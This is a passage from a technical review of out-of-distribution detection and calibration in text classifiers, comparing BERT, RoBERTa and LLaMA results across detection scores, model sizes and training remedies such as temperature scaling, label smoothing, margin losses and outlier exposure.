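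In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found a case where a simple feature is the one that generalizes to new text. The cue explanation usually assumes that such features fail on new text and that a classifier would generalize better without them. The study's classifiers label text as human or AI-written, and some of the new texts come from AI systems absent from training, which is a background shift. AUROC here measures how well a classifier separates AI text from human text, not how well it flags unfamiliar text.

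Smirnov argues that these classifiers rely mainly on typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. A pretrained network already represents typicality. A linear classifier on its frozen features separated human text from that of new AI systems with an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 83.1% for the fine-tuned model, which is 76% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. Smirnov then split the fine-tuned model's features into the part aligned with typicality and the part added by fine-tuning. On text from new systems, the typicality part had an AUROC of 72% to 86%, and the added part had 55% to 60%.

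In another test, Smirnov compared human and AI texts with the same typicality, as measured inside the model. The AUROC on new AI systems fell from 85% to 58%, but it stayed at 99% on news articles from a source used in training. The classifier had therefore learned other features that worked well on familiar text but hardly at all elsewhere, as the cue explanation predicts for spurious cues. But the explanation is wrong in this case about the simple feature, typicality, which accounts for most of the classifier's performance on new text.

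The fully fine-tuned model still performed better overall than the frozen one in four of five architectures when Smirnov trained both on the same data.

Typicality also causes confident mistakes. Formal human essays are highly predictable, and the fine-tuned classifier gave the median one a 99.5% probability of being AI-written. It gave only about 10.5% to AI text generated with more randomness, which is less predictable. A threshold on the classifier's confidence would accept most of the formal essays as familiar and leave them mislabelled. Removing typicality from the features is not an easy fix, because the classifier would lose most of its ability to recognise text from new AI systems.

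## Experiments with language models of billions of parameters

Language models with billions of parameters are mostly trained to predict the next token, rather than to fill in missing words like BERT and RoBERTa. Experiments that fine-tune these models give direct evidence on whether large fine-tuned models flag unfamiliar text less reliably than small ones. Experiments that keep the weights frozen, or only prompt the model, show what a large model can do before fine-tuning.

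### Frozen LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. For cross-task shift, the familiar texts were SST-2 film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the unfamiliar ones came from datasets for other tasks. For semantic shift, they took the banking or travel requests in CLINC150 and treated half of the intents as familiar. If transfer requests were familiar, for example, a detector might have to flag a question about an account balance.

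These models have no task head, so Liu and colleagues adapt the usual scores. For distance scores, they use the vector of the last token, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. For MSP, they add a marker after the text to prompt an output, and read off the probabilities of the next token. A class name can take several tokens ("positive" splits into "posi" and "tive"), so they use only the first token of each name and take the highest probability among these. If two names share a first token, they rename one.

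Suppose the model gives "posi" 30%, "negative" 5% and all other tokens 65%. The MSP is then 30%, or 86% after rescaling the two class probabilities to add up to 1. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses. This matters because, without rescaling, the other tokens act as a "none of these" output, which an ordinary task head lacks.

The table gives AUROC for the frozen models.

| Familiar text | Shift | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
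|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | cross-task | Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| SST-2 | cross-task | MSP | 90.5% | 93.9% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | cross-task | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | cross-task | MSP | 44.1% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Banking intents | semantic | Mahalanobis | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| Banking intents | semantic | MSP | 72.0% | 73.9% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
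| Travel intents | semantic | Mahalanobis | 89.5% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| Travel intents | semantic | MSP | 58.4% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 73.9% |

Mahalanobis distance detects cross-task shift almost perfectly at every model size, so larger models have little room to improve. The largest model is clearly the best at detecting semantic shift. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar banking requests, the 7B model accepts 56.8% of the unfamiliar ones and the 65B model 25.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that detection of semantic shift improves with scale, but on banking intents the three smaller models perform about equally and only the 65B model does better, which is weak evidence for a steady trend.

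The fall in MSP on SST-2, from 90.5% at 7B to 77.6% at 65B, is weak evidence that large models are worse at out-of-distribution detection. Nobody had trained these models on sentiment, and the input contains no instruction to classify it, so the probability of "posi" depends largely on how each model happens to continue the text. Other frozen models of about 7 billion parameters got very different results on the same test, with 41.3% for OPT, an older Meta model, and 91.7% for Llama 2. MSP also improves with size on both sets of intents.

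Compressing a model can affect out-of-distribution detection more than changing its size. When Liu and colleagues rounded the 7B model's weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on SST-2 fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. The four model sizes differ by only 0.3 points on the same test.

### Does the choice of score matter less in larger frozen models?

On frozen BERT and Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors that use no class labels. The first is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the familiar texts. The second, ReSCOPED, uses the density of familiar texts near the new one.

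ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on the frozen vectors of familiar texts. The diffusion model learns $s(z)$, the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the density increases most steeply at the point $z$. The detector then computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))},$$

where the denominator measures how sharply the density curves. For a standard Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T$ is the squared length of $z$ divided by $d$. With 100 dimensions, nearly all points in the cloud have a length close to 10 and a $T$ close to 1. A point of length 20 has a $T$ of 4, and a point at the exact centre has a $T$ of 0. Both are unusual, although the density is highest at the centre. The detector therefore flags values of $T$ that are rare among familiar texts, whether they are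 high or low.

On SST, where the unfamiliar text comes from other corpora, Mahalanobis distance beat ReSCOPED by 17.5 points of AUROC in the smallest Qwen3 model, 5.8 in the middle one and 0.2 in the largest. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. Scores converge similarly in their image experiments, but on CLINC150 the two scores were already equal in the smallest Qwen3 model, so the evidence from text comes from SST alone. The conclusion also covers only scores that use the feature vector, which MSP does not. In frozen LLaMA on SST-2, the gap between Mahalanobis distance and MSP grew from 9 points at 7B to 21 at 65B.

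Which model detects unfamiliar text better on SST also depends on the score. BERT has a small lead over Qwen3 with Mahalanobis distance, but with ReSCOPED the largest Qwen3 reaches 94.9% and BERT reaches 80.2%.

Distance scores can still rank texts backwards in larger models. Saghir repeated the test with hateful tweets on five frozen models from four families, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. In all five, the hateful tweets tended to get smaller distances than the ordinary ones.

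### LLaMA after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the 7B model. They trained it to write the name of the correct class after the text, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights as they are and learns a small correction to some of them:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $W$ is a pretrained $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times 16$, and $A$ is $16 \times 4{,}096$. Four such corrections in each of the model's 32 layers contain about 17 million trainable parameters in total, or 0.25% of the model.

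The table compares the result with fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The values are AUROCs.

| Familiar text | Score | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, frozen | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 96.9% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| SST-2 | MSP | 88.9% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 98.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MSP | 94.6% | 44.1% | 95.9% |
| Banking intents | Mahalanobis | 82.1% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
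| Banking intents | MSP | 67.0% | 72.0% | 93.6% |

Fine-tuned LLaMA flags unfamiliar text better than fine-tuned RoBERTa in every row. Since LLaMA has about twenty times as many parameters, this is evidence against large fine-tuned models being worse at the task. MSP on LLaMA is still far from reliable. With SST-2 as the familiar text, it misses 29.8% of the unfamiliar texts at the 95% threshold, compared with 61.3% for MSP on RoBERTa and 0.4% for Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned LLaMA.

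LLaMA's advantage may not come from its size, because the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning method. Pretraining alone can make a noticeable difference. On banking intents, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 92.1% for fine-tuned OPT, 95.8% for LLaMA and 96.7% for Llama 2, although all three models have about 7 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning helped most under semantic shift. The fine-tuned 7B model reached 95.8% on banking intents and 98.0% on travel intents, slightly better than the frozen 65B model. Fine-tuning on labelled examples therefore improved results about as much as using a model nine times larger.

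Fine-tuning did almost no harm to detection by Mahalanobis distance under cross-task shift, but Liu and colleagues didn't test background shift. They left IMDb out of the unfamiliar texts for SST-2 because both are sentiment datasets, so they didn't test the large model on the pair where fine-tuning most harmed detection with the smaller RoBERTa-base.

They also varied the number of labelled examples. The fine-tuned model's MSP had an AUROC of 76.8% when the model trained on five examples per class from SST-2, and 94.7% when it trained on all the data. This fits part of Kong and colleagues' explanation that overconfidence comes from combining many parameters with few labels. With enough labels, the many parameters did no visible harm to detection. Cosine distance, which uses the angle between the new text's vector and those of familiar texts, needed far fewer labels. With one example per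 newsgroup topic, the classifier was only 46.3% accurate, but cosine distance still separated newsgroup posts from other text with an AUROC of 99.1%.

### A new head or a generated label

Developers build a classifier from BERT by adding a task head, and they can do the same with LLaMA by replacing the layer that predicts the next token. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with training the model to generate the label. They trained on all of SST-2 and used text from other tasks as the unfamiliar text. Every score detected unfamiliar text better in the model that generated labels, and the difference was largest for distance scores. They report the results as training curves, without exact values.

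With a new head, distance-based detection got worse during training, as Uppaal and colleagues had found with RoBERTa. When the model generated labels instead, the familiar texts also split into one cluster per class, but these clusters stayed apart from the unfamiliar texts. Liu and colleagues' curves show that long training can still harm detection in this setup, especially with MSP and energy, so their description of the problem as solved is too strong.

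They attribute the advantage to the similarity between generating a label and the model's pretraining task. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this explanation as one of the study's findings, although no experiment tested it separately. Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests, more specifically, that generating labels helps because the model keeps its pretrained output layer and so has no randomly initialized head to distort the features. If training the new head before fine-tuning the whole model closed the gap, the random initialization would be the likely cause.

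"Generative" has another meaning in research on classifiers, which can make these results confusing. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, use it for a classifier that models the text and the label together:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

One version puts each possible label in front of the text and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Liu and colleagues compute the training loss only on the label's tokens, so their method trains only the second term, $\log p(y \mid x)$, as training an ordinary task head does. Their result therefore isn't evidence that modelling the text itself improves detection.

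### Angles between text vectors

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the shape of the embedding space, which contains the model's text vectors. Vectors in an isotropic space point in all directions about equally, while those in an anisotropic space lie within a narrow cone. The researchers measure anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of all pairs of texts, which would be near 0 in an isotropic space.

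For CLINC150 requests, the average cosine similarity between vectors is 0.9991 in RoBERTa-large and 0.4731 in LLaMA-7B, corresponding to typical angles of about 2 and 62 degrees. LLaMA's vectors are much more spread out than RoBERTa's, but calling them isotropic, as the paper does, is an exaggeration.

When vectors lie in a narrow cone, cosine distance is less sensitive, but this doesn't necessarily remove any information. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but subtracting their mean, (100, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. Mahalanobis distance subtracts a mean and rescales each direction, so it can use differences that barely affect cosine distance.

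The results with frozen models only partly fit this account. On SST-2, frozen RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 91.9% with cosine distance and 97.1% with Mahalanobis distance, while LLaMA-7B scored about 99% with both. But on newsgroup posts, both models scored 99.8% with cosine distance, even though RoBERTa's embeddings occupy a narrow cone.

Anisotropy is a less convincing explanation for LLaMA's advantage when the models are fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned RoBERTa confused similar banking requests, for example taking "what are my bills this month" for a question about an account balance. They attribute this to anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone. But RoBERTa was also 14 points behind LLaMA on these requests with Mahalanobis distance, which a narrow cone shouldn't affect much. Fine-tuning also spreads the vectors out, as Uppaal and colleagues found with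 RoBERTa-base. Better pretrained knowledge of what the requests mean could explain LLaMA's advantage equally well.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own pretrained version

A language model also assigns a probability to the text itself, so a detector can work without classes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tune a pretrained model to predict the tokens of familiar texts, then compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to a text.

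The method starts from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If familiar texts come from a distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and unfamiliar ones from $p_{\text{out}}$, the best possible score is the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. No other score catches more unfamiliar texts for the same share of false alarms. The fine-tuned model provides an estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$, but nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ in advance. Zhang and colleagues assume that unfamiliar input will at least be ordinary human language, and use the pretrained model as a stand-in:

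$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\log p_{\text{pre}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr].$$

A high ratio means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability by less than it did for familiar text.

Suppose a film review has 10 tokens. The pretrained model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50, and fine-tuning on reviews raises this to 1 in 20. The ratio of the pretrained likelihood to the fine-tuned likelihood is then $(20/50)^{10}$, or about 0.0001. A news headline has 5 tokens, with probabilities of 1 in 20 before fine-tuning and 1 in 25 after it, so its ratio is $(25/20)^5$, or about 3. The headline's higher ratio correctly marks it as less familiar. The fine-tuned likelihood alone would mark the review as less familiar, because the headline is shorter and therefore about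 a million times more probable.

The same thing happens with real text. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and the much shorter SST-2 sentences as the unfamiliar text, likelihood from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning it ranked the two almost exactly backwards. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 100%. Across seven unfamiliar datasets, the ratio missed at most 0.1% of texts at the 95% threshold, while Mahalanobis distance on Uppaal and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa missed between 8.7% and 28.5% on the same tests. A large fine-tuned model can therefore detect cross-task shift very well if the operator also has the pretrained model.

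Semantic shift was harder to detect. The next table gives AUROCs for requests to dialogue systems. The last row shows Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which Zhang and colleagues reran on the same data. It uses a much smaller classifier with Mahalanobis distance and, unlike the other methods, uses intent labels.

| Detector | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood | 96.0% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
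| Llama 2 7B, ratio | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, ratio | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Small classifier, Mahalanobis | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

On CLINC150, the small classifier misses 9.2% of unsupported requests, while Llama 2 7B misses 38.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most on this dataset because it has 150 familiar intents, far more than the other two datasets. The comparison shows how much labels can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

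After fine-tuning, the two sizes of Llama 2 performed almost equally on requests, but the larger model did worse on three of the four spam datasets. For all four, the fine-tuning data contained only legitimate messages. The AUROC of the ratio was lower for the larger model on text messages (81.0% against 86.6%), mailing-list posts (93.3% against 96.7%) and a public collection of emails (94.1% against 96.0%). Both models reached 99% on company emails. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

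Plain likelihood also did better than the ratio on text messages, at 96.0% for the 7B model. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages break the assumption that unfamiliar input is ordinary language. Both models assign a misspelled word low probability, so the ratio cancels much of the evidence that the word is unusual.

Short questions are another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, using general questions as the unfamiliar input. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the 7B version calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60% and concluded that there are 30 plants. Because the model's answers to such questions are odd, Zhang and colleagues also computed the ratio on the answers. The table shows AUROCs for MetaMath and for a 7B model fine-tuned on legal text.

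| Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 21.4% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 13.0% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 96.8% | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 24.6% | 90.8% | 39.2% |
| Law | BoolQ | 38.7% | 88.8% | 13.1% |
| Law | PIQA | 92.4% | 99.2% | 0.5% |

The score that works best for the mathematics model works worst for the legal model on two of the three datasets, and on PIQA it ranks the questions almost exactly backwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone as the most consistent choice, but this was no better than guessing (49.6%) when the 13B version of MetaMath was used to separate school mathematics problems from SQuAD questions. An operator with no examples of unfamiliar questions would have little basis for choosing among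 the scores.

### Prompted models and unseen intents

Developers can also skip fine-tuning and ask a large model whether a request fits any known intent. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Each model received a list of intents plus a "fallback" option for everything else. The list omitted half of the intents in each dataset, so requests with those intents represented semantic shift.

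Their small model is a classification head on a frozen, distilled version of RoBERTa. It flags a request as having an unseen intent when the MSP is below 90%. They also built a hybrid in which the small model proposes an intent and the large one accepts or rejects it. For each dataset, the table shows the share of unseen-intent requests caught, followed by the macro F1 on familiar intents.

| System | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | Insurance requests |
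|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 56.0%, 95.9% | 42.5%, 92.7% | 85.6%, 72.3% |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 82.9%, 88.5% | 66.0%, 77.2% | 80.7%, 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, up to 10 examples per intent | 87.1%, 94.8% | 54.9%, 90.6% | 70.7%, 91.1% |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 96.8%, 95.8% | 62.7%, 93.0% | 79.8%, 86.4% |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 99.4%, 90.5% | 84.0%, 89.7% | 85.6%, 82.3% |

GPT-4o caught many more unseen intents than the small classifier on the two public datasets. On insurance requests from a real company, with about five training examples per intent, the small classifier caught more but handled familiar requests much worse. The fixed 90% threshold probably explains part of both results, since a classifier trained on few examples is rarely that confident. Without AUROCs, one can't separate a system's ability to recognise unfamiliar requests from its general tendency to reject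 requests. Changing the wording of the prompt has a similar effect to moving a threshold. On BANKING77, the sceptical prompt raised the share of unseen intents caught from 62.7% to 84.0% and lowered F1 on familiar intents by 3 points.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes large language models as struggling with out-of-scope detection without additional training, but this description fits older models better. Sali and Toraman compare their results with an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on BANKING77, where the F1 score for unseen intents was 33.8%. GPT-4o scored 71.6% with a similar method, though the prompts and the choice of intents differed.

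The number of intents also matters, as *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) had found. When Sali and Toraman increased the number of familiar intents in CLINC150 from 37 to 112, the share of unseen intents that GPT-4o detected when given only the intents' names fell from 87.4% to 78.7%. With the hybrid and its balanced prompt, the share fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%.

Sali and Toraman take GPT-4o's lead over the other two models as support for the finding that detection improves with scale, but OpenAI and Google haven't published the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the three models differ in many other ways. In a test on CLINC150 with intent names only, GPT-4o detected 81% of unseen intents and the other two about 55%. In the hybrid with the balanced prompt, all three detected between 95% and 97%. The gap almost disappeared when the models only had to check one intent, so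 much of it came from the difficulty of choosing among 75 at once.

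## Experiments that change the training or the confidence score

Developers can try to correct a fine-tuned classifier's overconfidence by rescaling its probabilities, changing the training loss, averaging several models or training on examples of unfamiliar text. Each remedy also tests an explanation for the overconfidence, because removing the supposed cause should also remove the problem.

### Temperature scaling

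Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as a repair for poor calibration. It divides every logit by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. The developer chooses $T$ after training, using held-out familiar examples. If the only error is that training made all the logits too large by the same factor, dividing the logits by $T$ corrects it.

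With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve detection by MSP. Let $g$ be the size of the gap between the two logits. Then

$$\mathrm{MSP}_T(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}},$$

which increases with $g$ for every positive $T$. The order of the texts therefore stays the same, and so do the AUROC and both versions of FAR95. For example, an MSP of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2. At $T=2$ the same gap gives 75%, so a cut-off at 75% now flags exactly the texts that a cut-off at 90% flagged before.

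The results of Chen and colleagues agree with this. The table gives FAR95, the share of OOD texts missed.

| Trained on | Number of classes | MSP | MSP with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | two | 90.50% | 90.50% |
| IMDB | two | 79.20% | 79.20% |
| Tweets | two | 89.76% | 89.76% |
| Wikipedia comments | two | 96.29% | 96.29% |
| News Category | more than two | 72.16% | 68.94% |
| AG News | more than two | 85.06% | 80.19% |
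| ROSTD requests | more than two | 51.24% | 52.15% |
| CLINC150 requests | more than two | 19.08% | 15.90% |

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how texts rank by MSP. Suppose one text has logits of 2, 0 and 0 and another has 9, 8 and 0. At $T=1$ the first has the higher MSP, 79% against 73%. At $T=5$ the second has the higher MSP, 50% against 43%. The second text scores lower at $T=1$ because it has a close rival class, while a high temperature gives more weight to how far the top logit exceeds the average. This could help when familiar texts often fall between two related topics. In the cross-task test with 20 Newsgroups, scaling cut FAR95 from 50.0% to 31.4%. However, Chen and colleagues used a variant meant for detection, so a temperature chosen for calibration might not give the same gain.

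In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, temperature scaling brought RoBERTa's ECE on familiar text below 1% for all three tasks. Under shift, it lowered ECE from 3.6% to 1.5% on MNLI, but only from 11.9% to 11.2% on HellaSWAG. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on the familiar SWAG examples and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so a temperature chosen on familiar text was far too low for the shifted text. Logits that are uniformly too large can therefore explain the small error on familiar text but not the large one under this shift.

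### Label smoothing and focal loss

With ordinary cross-entropy, a larger gap between the correct class's logit and the others always lowers the loss. Label smoothing prevents this by changing the training target. With three classes and the usual setting, the target is 90% for the correct class and 5% for each of the others, instead of 100% and 0%. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of $\log 18$, or about 2.9, and rises beyond that. If logit growth causes overconfidence on shifted text, label smoothing should reduce that overconfidence.

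Dan and Roth tested this on their five BERT models under the background shift from SNLI to MNLI.

| Layers and width | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 128 | 19.64% | 18.34% | 3.65% | 47.73% | 56.57% |
| 4 layers, 256 | 15.61% | 12.92% | 6.17% | 56.57% | 61.83% |
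| 4 layers, 512 | 14.55% | 11.16% | 6.82% | 57.61% | 63.91% |
| 8 layers, 512 | 15.43% | 9.38% | 6.91% | 63.13% | 66.76% |
| 12 layers, 768 (BERT-base) | 7.25% | 4.06% | 4.98% | 69.88% | 71.35% |

The smallest model went from the worst calibrated to the best. It also overtook BERT-base under the shift from Quora questions to tweets, with an ECE of 5.1% against 7.1%. The advantage of larger BERT models under shift therefore depends on the training loss, and a developer with a small model can remove it by changing the loss, without adding parameters.

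Part of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. With smoothing, the smallest model's accuracy on MNLI rose by 9 points. If the model was overconfident in every bin both with and without smoothing, its average confidence fell by about 7 points, and the accuracy gain accounts for slightly more than half of the 16-point fall in ECE. Dan and Roth don't explain why smoothing made the model so much more accurate.

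Label smoothing makes calibration worse on familiar text. RoBERTa's ECE rose from 1.9% to 6.4% on SNLI and from 1.8% to 8.8% on SWAG, according to *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. A model trained towards 90% confidence will tend to be underconfident on examples that it nearly always gets right. Under shift, the largest change was on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.9% to 2.1%, but on MNLI it rose from 3.6% to 4.5%. One would expect these results if smoothing lowers confidence nearly everywhere, which helps most where the model makes many mistakes, so they aren't evidence that the model has learned to recognise unfamiliar text.

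Focal loss reduces the incentive for high confidence in a different way. With $p$ as the probability of the correct class, it is

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p.$$

With focal loss at $\gamma = 3$, an example with $p = 0.9$ contributes a thousandth of its usual cross-entropy, while one with $p = 0.5$ contributes an eighth. Training therefore concentrates on examples the model has not yet learned. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss is not minimized at any finite gap between logits, so it slows the growth of the logits without stopping it.

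Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with five losses. Focal loss, label smoothing and a loss that directly penalises calibration error all gave better calibration than cross-entropy, and focal loss was competitive on both familiar and shifted text. Focal loss also had the lowest FAR95, which here means the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged. Changing the loss can therefore improve detection in a way that temperature scaling can't, because it changes the logits of different texts by different amounts. But FAR95 was still relatively high for sentiment and inference, even with focal loss.

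### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models trained with different random seeds. If overconfidence depends partly on the seed, the models should be confident in different wrong answers, and averaging should lower the ensemble's confidence in each of them.

Xiao and colleagues averaged five models and found the benefit smaller than earlier work on networks without pretraining had suggested. Temperature scaling reduced ECE more, at a fraction of the cost. They suggest that the members are too similar because all five start from the same pretrained checkpoint. The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If each of $M$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

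$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Averaging five independent models reduces the variance to 20% of a single model's, but averaging five models with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 84%. Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. A test would require ensembles whose members start from different checkpoints.

Detection results suggest that the benefit of combining models also depends on the kind of shift. When Chen and colleagues combined the confidence scores of five RoBERTa models, the share of texts that MSP missed fell from 56.9% to 48.8% under semantic shift, but only from 88.9% to 88.4% under background shift. All five models started from the same checkpoint in both cases, so similarity between them can't by itself explain the difference. The models can assign an article on an unseen topic to different known topics, but their predictions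 have little reason to differ when a review in a new style clearly praises a film.

An operator can avoid running an ensemble by training one model to imitate it. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, did this with RoBERTa-base. They applied temperature scaling to each member of an ensemble, then trained a student model to match the ensemble's probabilities. The student's calibration correlated with its teacher's, and its calibration on shifted text was competitive with that of methods that need more computation. This complicates comparisons that use DistilBERT as the small model, because some of its calibration may come from the larger model it was distilled from.

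### Contrastive and margin losses

Cross-entropy only requires that the head can separate the classes, so each class can spread over a large region of feature space, and unfamiliar text can fall inside that region. If this is why detection fails, pulling each class into a tighter cluster should improve distance scores.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tested two losses that do this, each added to cross-entropy. The supervised contrastive loss raises the cosine similarity of texts from the same class and lowers it for texts from different classes, but has almost no effect once the classes are moderately far apart. The margin loss works on squared distances between feature vectors $h$:

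$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_i \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{n \in N_i} \max\bigl(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\bigr).$$

For each text $i$ in a training batch, $P_i$ contains the other texts in its class and $N_i$ contains the texts in other classes. The first term pulls texts of the same class together. The second pushes two texts of different classes apart until their squared distance reaches $\xi$, the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch.

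With RoBERTa-large on cross-task shift, the margin loss cut the average share of texts that Mahalanobis distance missed from 7.3% to 1.7%, with no noticeable drop in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from SST-2, where the share fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. The supervised contrastive loss raised the average to 10.5%. The margin loss barely improved MSP, which missed 33.7% of texts instead of 35.0%, as one would expect if the loss mainly changes how the features spread out.

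The remedy also narrowed the gap between model sizes.

| Model | FAR95, ordinary training | FAR95, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 21.5% | 8.1% |
| BERT-large | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.3% | 1.7% |

The large versions miss fewer texts in both columns, which is further evidence against the claim that larger models are worse at detecting cross-task shift. But each base model trained with the margin loss does better than the large model of the same family trained without it, so the training loss mattered more here than size.

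The margin loss helped much less with semantic shift. When Zhou and colleagues held one class out of training, the share of missed texts fell from 74.1% to 72.7% for newsgroup topics and rose from 56.1% to 61.3% for types of question. They left out background shift because a classifier can still label such text correctly.

Chen and colleagues filled this gap with RoBERTa-base. Under background shift, the margin loss lowered the average FAR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 81.0% to 51.7%. That is better than the 60.3% from training the head first, but worse than the 36.9% from GNOME, which also uses the frozen model. Under semantic shift, the margin loss raised FAR95 from 33.9% to 37.6%. The supervised contrastive loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning under both shifts.

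Results for background shift varied widely around the average. With SST-2 as the familiar text, the share of IMDB reviews missed fell from 91.3% to 32.6%, and in the reverse test, the share of SST-2 reviews missed fell from 47.8% to 4.7%. With Wikipedia comments as the familiar text, the margin loss still missed about 96% of tweets. The film-review results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning must erase the style and length of a text from its features. Reviews from the other source became easier to detect even though the loss pulls all positive reviews together, whatever their style, which might be expected to erase more of this information.

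### Training on examples of unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplied the unfamiliar texts that ordinary training lacks. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p(c \mid x')\Bigr].$$

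The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for an outlier $x'$. The outliers come from different datasets than the test texts, so the classifier has to generalize from one kind of unfamiliar text to others.

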